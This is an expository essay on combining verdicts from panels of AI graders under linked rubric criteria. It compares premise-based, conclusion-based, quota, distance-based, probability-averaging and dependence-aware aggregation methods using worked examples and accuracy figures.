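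The last condition is usually called systematicity. *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, Grandi and Porello, 2012) splits it into independence, meaning each criterion is decided separately, and neutrality, meaning the same standard applies to all criteria.

The opening example proves the theorem for three graders. Two judge that P is met, two that Q is met, and two that R is unmet. Since the graders are interchangeable and the same standard applies to every verdict, the panel must adopt all three of these judgments or none of them. If it adopts all three, it accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. If it adopts none, it must take the opposite verdicts, rejecting both premises and accepting the conclusion. Either way, it breaks the connection rule.

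This argument doesn't depend on majority rule, so changing the number of votes needed doesn't help if every verdict still needs the same number. A larger odd panel has the same problem when (*n* − 1)/2 graders accept both premises, one accepts only P, one accepts only Q, and the rest accept neither. Each of the three judgments then has (*n* + 1)/2 supporters. An even panel can fail on a single criterion. If half the graders accept P and half reject it, "met" and "unmet" have equal support, so the panel must adopt both or neither.

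Mongin thinks systematicity has little to recommend it except that many voting rules satisfy it. He considers independence easier to defend, because it prevents whoever writes the agenda from changing the result on one question by adding or removing others. That argument is somewhat persuasive for rubrics, which developers often revise. But independence also prevents the panel from using its verdicts on P and Q when it decides R, even though those verdicts are the reasons for R.

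### What each method gives up

The next table lists the main ways to keep combined verdicts consistent, the condition each one drops, and its result for the three graders in the opening example.

| Method | What it gives up | Result in the opening example |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based voting | R no longer depends on the votes for R | P met, Q met, pass |
| Conclusion-based voting | Verdicts on the premises | Fail, with no verdict on P or Q |
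| "Met" only if all graders agree | Equal treatment of "met" and "unmet" | P unmet, Q unmet, fail |
| More than two thirds needed for either verdict | A verdict on every criterion | Nothing decided |
| Closest consistent verdict set | Separate decisions on each criterion | Three-way tie |
| One grader decides | Equal treatment of graders | That grader's verdicts |

A developer could also drop the first condition and use majority voting only for panels whose majority verdicts are always consistent, such as those that satisfy List's unidimensional alignment. But nobody can tell before the vote whether a panel will meet this requirement.

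Premise-based voting keeps a majority verdict for each premise and gives a reason for every failure. Its main drawback is that, with three or more premises, it can pass an answer that every grader would fail, as in the example of the three workers. Mongin describes a version of the impossibility theorem for this case. If the premises have enough logical links, no method can at once decide each premise separately, respect unanimous verdicts on every criterion, including the conclusion, and avoid giving one grader control of all the premises.

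Overruling a unanimous panel can be reasonable. Suppose three graders each reject a different one of three premises. All three then reject the conclusion, but each does so because of an objection that the other two reject. If the graders have an accuracy of 0.8 and make independent mistakes, this pattern occurs on 1.3 per cent of answers that meet all three premises and on 0.3 per cent of those that fail one particular premise.

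Conclusion-based voting follows the graders' overall verdicts but gives the developer no agreed reason for them. A developer who wants reasons can take the votes in sequence. *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules* (Dietrich and List, 2007) describes rules under which a group votes on one question at a time and skips any question that its earlier decisions have already settled. If the panel in the opening example votes on R first, it rejects R. It then accepts whichever premise it votes on next, P or Q, and has to reject the other without a vote. If it votes on both premises first, which is premise-based voting, it accepts both and the answer passes.

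The order of the questions therefore determines the result. Dietrich and List prove that a sequential rule avoids this dependence on order only if the corresponding separate votes would be consistent. A developer who uses a sequential rule should fix the order before seeing any verdicts.

### Changing the number of votes required

Under an "and" rule, the paradox requires the panel to accept every premise, so a higher threshold for premises looks like a natural remedy. With *k* premises, suppose the panel accepts a premise only if the share of "met" verdicts is above

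1 − 1/(2*k*),

and still decides the conclusion by majority. Accepted premises then have the level of agreement that rules out the paradox, which is more than 75 per cent for two premises and more than 95 per cent for ten.

This quota rule prevents the panel from accepting the premises and rejecting the conclusion, but the panel can still reject a premise and accept the conclusion. If two graders accept everything and the third accepts only P, then R passes by two votes to one while Q falls short of 75 per cent, so the panel calls the answer acceptable but incomplete. For three graders with an accuracy of 0.8 and an answer that meets both premises, such contradictions occur 44.2 per cent of the time, whereas the paradox occurs 9.8 per cent of the time under majority voting.

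Dietrich and List give a general test for whether a set of thresholds guarantees consistent verdicts. It applies to every group of verdicts that can't all be true together but would be consistent if any one of them were removed. If the group has *z* verdicts and there are *n* graders, the numbers of votes needed to establish the verdicts must add up to more than *n*(*z* − 1). Otherwise the graders' votes could establish all of them at once.

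For the "and" rule and three graders, "P met", "Q met" and "R unmet" form one such group, so their thresholds must add up to at least 7. "R met" and "P unmet" form another, so R must require at least as many "met" votes as P, and by the same reasoning at least as many as Q. If the panel must also reach a verdict on every criterion, the only solution is to require all three votes for "met" on P, Q and R. The same calculation leads to a unanimity requirement for any panel size and any number of premises.

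Requiring unanimity for "met", which Autorubric offers as an option, is therefore a consistent way to apply an all-or-nothing rubric, but it is very strict. Three graders with an accuracy of 0.8 would pass only 26.2 per cent of the answers that meet both premises, although they would wrongly pass just 0.4 per cent of those that meet only one. This method avoids inconsistency only because the connection rule is fixed. If the graders also voted on the rule, Mongin's main theorem would apply, and every method that decided each criterion separately and respected unanimity would give one grader control of all the verdicts.

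A panel can instead leave some criteria undecided. If "met" and "unmet" need the same number of votes, Dietrich and List's inequality requires that number to be more than *k*/(*k* + 1) of the panel with *k* premises, or more than two thirds with two premises. Panels of three would again need unanimity, so they would often decide nothing. A panel of nine would need seven votes. It could accept P and Q with seven votes each but leave R undecided because only five graders accept both. The developer could then deduce R from the premises without contradicting any verdict.

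### The closest consistent verdict set

A distance-based rule picks the consistent set of verdicts with the smallest total distance from all the graders' sets. The distance between two sets is the number of criteria on which they differ.

In the opening example, accepting P, Q and R matches Grader 1 and differs from each of the other graders on two criteria, for a total of 4. Accepting only P, as Grader 2 does, also gives 4, and so does accepting only Q, as Grader 3 does. Rejecting all three gives 5. The rule therefore produces a three-way tie between the graders' own verdict sets, one of which passes the answer. With three graders and two premises, this is the only pattern that produces the paradox, so the rule ties whenever the paradox occurs.

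The rule reverses the majority verdict with the narrowest margin, and ties for the narrowest margin are less common in larger panels. Suppose nine graders accept P by 7 votes to 2 and Q by 6 to 3, but reject R by 5 to 4. The rule reverses the verdict on R, and the answer passes. If, for another answer, they accept P by 6 to 3 and Q by 5 to 4, but reject R by 7 to 2, the rule reverses the verdict on Q, and the answer fails as incomplete. Premise-based voting would pass both answers, and conclusion-based voting would fail both.

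The developer can also change how much a disagreement about the conclusion, R, adds to the distance. If it adds less than a disagreement about a premise, the only winner in the opening example is the set of verdicts that accepts all three criteria. If it adds more, the answer fails, but there is still a tie over which premise to reject.

Finding the closest set can be slow. Endriss and colleagues show that quota rules and premise-based voting take only polynomial time, while computing the result of a distance-based rule is among the hardest problems in a class called "parallel access to NP". No known algorithm solves every such problem efficiently. Slavkovik (2016), in *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation*, calls the amount of computation required a serious shortcoming of the field, but adds that people have found good optimisation methods for other computationally demanding problems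 in logic.

An all-or-nothing rubric avoids this difficulty. The software takes a majority vote on each criterion and, if the panel has accepted every premise but not the conclusion, reverses the closest vote. This takes a fraction of a second, even for the 57 criteria in Harvey's takeover memo. The general result matters when a rubric has many overlapping rules, because reversing one verdict can then break another rule.

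### Which method is right more often

Since the true verdicts on an answer exist independently of the votes, we can also compare methods by accuracy. The next table shows the percentage of answers on which the panel is right about R, for three graders who judge each premise with an accuracy of 0.8, make independent mistakes, and deduce R.

| The answer meets | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
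| Both premises | 80.3 | 70.5 |
| One premise | 90.7 | 93.1 |
| Neither premise | 98.9 | 99.5 |

The two methods differ only on answers where the paradox occurs. Premise-based voting passes those answers and conclusion-based voting fails them, so premise-based voting is better when the answer deserves to pass and worse when it doesn't. List shows that this holds for panels of any odd size. When a rubric lists faults, premise-based voting is better on answers with no faults, and conclusion-based voting is better at flagging answers with at least one.

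A panel can also reach the right conclusion by accident. Suppose an answer is supported but incomplete, and the panel finds it complete but unsupported. The panel correctly fails the answer but gets both premises wrong. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Wlodek Rabinowicz, whose work List extends, distinguish between reaching the truth "regardless of reasons" and reaching it "for the right reasons", which also requires correct verdicts on the premises. Conclusion-based voting produces no panel verdicts on the premises, so List counts it as right for the right reasons when more than half the graders each get every verdict right.

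By that standard, premise-based voting is always at least as good as conclusion-based voting. Whichever premises the answer meets, the panel in the table is right for the right reasons on 80.3 per cent of answers with premise-based voting and 70.5 per cent with conclusion-based voting. About ten of the 90.7 percentage points in the middle row come from panels that were wrong about at least one premise. This may not matter to a developer who only filters answers, but it should matter to one who sends the failed criteria to a model for revision, because the model would be correcting the wrong fault.

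Adding graders widens the gap between premise-based and conclusion-based voting if their accuracy is below List's threshold. With two premises and an accuracy between 0.5 and 0.707, a growing panel becomes almost certain to pass a good answer under premise-based voting and almost certain to fail it under conclusion-based voting. Long rubrics also widen the gap, even in small panels. When three graders with an accuracy of 0.9 judge answers that meet all ten premises, premise-based voting passes 75.3 per cent of them and conclusion-based voting only 28.0 per cent. When the answers meet nine of the ten, premise-based voting correctly fails 97.8 per cent and conclusion-based voting 99.6 per cent. Conclusion-based voting is therefore a poor choice for such a rubric unless wrong passes are very harmful.

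This comparison would change if the graders had independent evidence about R. If they judged R directly with an accuracy of 0.8, a majority of three would be right 89.6 per cent of the time on any answer. That is nine points better than premise-based voting when both premises are true and about one point worse when only one is. A developer would have to measure whether graders can judge a conclusion that well without rechecking its premises.

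### The cost of a wrong pass

Alabert and Farré compare the methods by two error rates, the share of good answers that fail and the share of bad answers that pass. They calculate the second rate for answers that meet exactly one premise, because those are the bad answers most likely to pass. If both errors have equal weight, premise-based voting is the best of these methods for every odd panel size and every accuracy above one half.

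That ranking can change when wrong passes carry more weight than wrong fails. Let *w* be the weight of a wrong pass and 1 − *w* the weight of a wrong fail. For three graders, Alabert and Farré prove that conclusion-based voting becomes better when *w* exceeds the graders' accuracy. At an accuracy of 0.8, a wrong pass must count more than four times as much as a wrong fail for conclusion-based voting to be better. This agrees with the table above, where premise-based voting gains 9.8 points on answers that meet both premises and loses 2.5 on those that meet one.

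With eleven graders and an accuracy of 0.75, premise-based voting passes 93.3 per cent of good answers and 3.3 per cent of bad ones, while conclusion-based voting passes 66.5 and 0.8 per cent. Conclusion-based voting is better only if a wrong pass counts more than about eleven times as much as a wrong fail.

Alabert and Farré also propose a compromise, the path-by-path rule. It passes an answer if the graders who accept both premises outnumber those who reject P and also outnumber those who reject Q. Suppose four of nine graders accept both premises, two accept only P, two accept only Q and one accepts neither. Three graders reject P and three reject Q, so the answer passes, although five of the nine would fail it. For the panel of eleven, the rule passes 77.8 per cent of good answers and 1.1 per cent of bad ones. It is the best of the three methods when a wrong pass counts between about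 7 and 55 times as much as a wrong fail. In panels of three or five, it gives the same results as conclusion-based voting.

Alabert and Farré suggest that their analysis in a sense solves the paradox, since a developer who fixes the weights of the two errors in advance can calculate which rule to use. The developer also needs to know the mix of answers. For example, suppose every answer meets at least one premise and both errors count equally. Three graders, each with an accuracy of 0.8, then make fewer mistakes with premise-based voting only if more than one answer in five meets both premises.

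Their theorem also assumes that graders are equally accurate on criteria that an answer meets and on those it fails. The lenient graders described earlier accept 95 per cent of criteria that are met and 30 per cent of those that are not. With three such graders, premise-based voting is right on 98.6 per cent of answers that meet both premises, and conclusion-based voting on 97.3 per cent. On answers that meet only one premise, premise-based voting is right 78.6 per cent of the time and conclusion-based voting 80.3 per cent. Conclusion-based voting is slightly better overall if the two kinds of answer are weighted equally, so developers should measure both kinds of grader error before relying on the general result.

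How the grades will be used should determine the method for combining verdicts. Failing some good answers is acceptable when a panel screens medical advice before patients see it, while passing a few bad ones does little harm when a panel selects examples for a person to read later.

### Averaging probabilities

Some AI graders can return a probability that a criterion is met instead of a yes-or-no verdict, and a developer could average these probabilities across the panel. Averaging uses information that a vote discards, because a vote would count both a 45 per cent and a 5 per cent probability that an answer is complete as "no".

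However, averaging doesn't remove the paradox if the developer then rounds each average to "met" or "unmet". Suppose the three graders give P probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, give Q probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, and each multiply their two probabilities to get R. The averages are 0.67 for P, 0.67 for Q and 0.39 for R. Rounding at one half accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion, as before. A single grader has the same problem if it gives P and Q a probability of 0.7 each, because R then has a probability of 0.49.

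The contradiction comes from the rounding, since a 67 per cent chance of meeting each premise is consistent with a 39 per cent chance of meeting both. Averaging resolves some cases in which the dissent is weak. If the two low probabilities rise from 0.2 to 0.45, the average for R becomes 0.54, and all three criteria pass.

Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010), in *A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues*, give a way to turn averages into consistent decisions. The method starts with a degree of belief in each statement and in its negation, such as the share of graders who accept it. Whenever several statements together imply another, the method raises belief in the implied statement to at least the lowest degree of belief among the statements that imply it. It repeats this until nothing changes, then accepts a statement if belief in it exceeds belief in its negation.

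In the opening example, "P met", "Q met" and "R unmet" each start with belief 2/3. Since "P met" and "Q met" imply "R met", belief in "R met" also rises to 2/3. Belief in "Q unmet" rises to 2/3 because "P met" and "R unmet" imply it, and belief in "P unmet" does too because "Q met" and "R unmet" imply it. Every statement then has the same belief as its negation, so the method leaves all three criteria undecided. For both of the nine-grader examples above, it gives the same verdicts as the distance-based rule.

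Camps and colleagues prove that their method's decisions always satisfy the connection rule, match the majority verdicts whenever those are consistent, and preserve unanimous verdicts from consistent graders. The drawback is that the verdict on one criterion can depend on votes about another. A developer can also require belief in a statement to exceed belief in its negation by a set margin, and leave closer cases undecided. With a margin of 0.15, the first nine-grader panel would still accept P but leave Q and R undecided.

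### Modelling how graders depend on each other

AI graders share many errors, so a developer may want to give less weight to agreement between graders that usually make the same mistakes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) does this with the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, where neighbouring particles tend to point the same way. In the paper, pairs of graders tend to vote the same way, and the strength of that tendency can depend on whether the criterion is really met.

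Let *vⱼ* be 1 if grader *j* marks a criterion met and 0 if it doesn't. In the most general version of the model, the logarithm of the odds that the criterion is met is

*b*₀ + the sum of *aⱼvⱼ* over all graders + the sum of *bⱼₖvⱼvₖ* over all pairs.

A weighted vote has only the first two parts. The third lets agreement between two particular graders count for more or less than their separate votes. If the dependence between graders is the same whether or not the criterion is met, the third part disappears and the best rule is again a weighted vote, but with a cut-off adjusted for that dependence. The software estimates the parameters from the pattern of votes, without needing the correct verdicts.

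Balasubramanian and colleagues tested ten language models on judging whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic, and whether a news summary was correct. The table gives each method's accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising, same dependence | Ising, dependence varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80.4 | 82.0 | 89.9 | 91.2 |
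| Toxicity | 69.5 | 69.4 | 78.0 | 79.2 |
| Summaries | 56.1 | 73.7 | 80.6 | 80.1 |

These gains are large, whereas Kohli found that better weighting helped little. The method also needs many graded items, and the figures in the table are based on 1,000 to 3,000 per task.

But each task had a single yes-or-no label. A developer who applied the model to P, Q and R separately could make each verdict more accurate and still get a contradiction, because nothing in the model links the criteria. Weighting graders has the same limitation. In the opening example, P fails only if Grader 3 has at least half the total weight, Q fails only if Grader 2 does, and R passes only if Grader 1 does. Weights therefore remove the contradiction only when one grader has at least half the total. Autorubric's example weights of 1, 1.2 and 1 do not remove it.

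Using different weights for each criterion can create contradictions that a plain majority would avoid. Suppose one grader accepts only P, another accepts only Q, and the third accepts neither. A plain majority rejects P, Q and R. But if the first grader's vote decides P because it is the best judge of evidence, and the second grader's vote decides Q for a similar reason, the panel accepts both premises while a majority still rejects R.

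A developer could make such a model consistent by having it select one whole set of verdicts. Two premises allow only four sets, and the model would estimate the probability of each from all the graders' verdicts. Balasubramanian and colleagues mention that their approach extends to more than two labels, but they don't test it on linked criteria. The number of sets doubles with each added premise, so a long rubric would need further simplifying assumptions.

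The most probable verdict set isn't always the best guide to the conclusion. Suppose three graders, each with an accuracy of 0.8, accept each of four premises by two votes to one. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent and that each premise was as likely to be true as false before the vote. Each premise then has an 80 per cent chance of being true, so the most probable verdict set accepts all four. But the chance that all four are true is only 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent, so the answer probably deserves to fail. A developer who cares mainly about the conclusion should weigh this probability against the harm a wrong pass or a wrong fail would do.

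### Sending contradictions to a person

A panel can keep majority voting on each criterion and send any answer with contradictory verdicts to a human reviewer. If the reviewer is always right, this is as accurate as the better of the two simple methods: premise-based voting when both premises are true, and conclusion-based voting when only one is. For three graders with an accuracy of 0.8, the final verdict on R is right 80.3 per cent of the time in the first case and 93.1 per cent in the second.

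The reviewer should see each grader's verdicts as well as the totals. In the opening example, the reviewer can tell from the totals only that something is wrong. With the individual verdicts, the reviewer can check whether a claim lacks support, as Grader 3 believes, and whether part of the question is unanswered, as Grader 2 believes.

For a pair of linked criteria, the reviewer's workload should usually be small, given the estimates of 0.3 to 7 per cent in the previous section, but it grows quickly as the rubric gets longer. With three graders of accuracy 0.9, almost half of the answers that meet all ten required criteria would go to the reviewer. The developer might do better to have the reviewer check a random sample instead, which would also catch some of the shared mistakes that produce no contradiction.

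### Rewriting the rubric

The simplest change is to remove "acceptable" from the rubric and have code deduce it from the panel's verdicts on P and Q, which is premise-based voting. The panel's verdicts can then no longer contradict each other, and the pipeline saves one call per grader if it grades criteria separately. The graders may still disagree as much as before, so the developer should record how many of them would have failed each answer that passed. If a third of the passes went to answers that most graders would have failed, the pass rate is less reliable than the consistent verdicts make it look.

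Removing the conclusion from the list isn't enough if the developer keeps another version of it elsewhere. The inconsistency would return if the developer applied a pass mark to each grader's total, or asked a separate question about overall quality that the graders answered by applying the same rule.

The developer can also merge the premises into one criterion, "every claim is supported and the question is fully answered". This gives the conclusion-based result, but it goes against the common advice to split compound criteria and doesn't record which half failed.

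An ordered scale keeps some of that information. Graders could choose between "some claims lack support", "supported but incomplete" and "supported and complete", and the panel could take the middle verdict. In the opening example, Grader 1 picks the top level, Grader 2 the middle one and Grader 3 the bottom one, so the panel finds the answer supported but incomplete. This method always gives the same pass or fail result as conclusion-based voting, but adds a reason that can't contradict the result.

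The scale does not record that Grader 3 thought the answer complete. If the developer had put completeness first, the same three opinions would have led to a verdict of complete but unsupported. An ordered scale therefore works better for criteria with a natural order, such as finding the right paper before finding its author's address, than for two equally important requirements.
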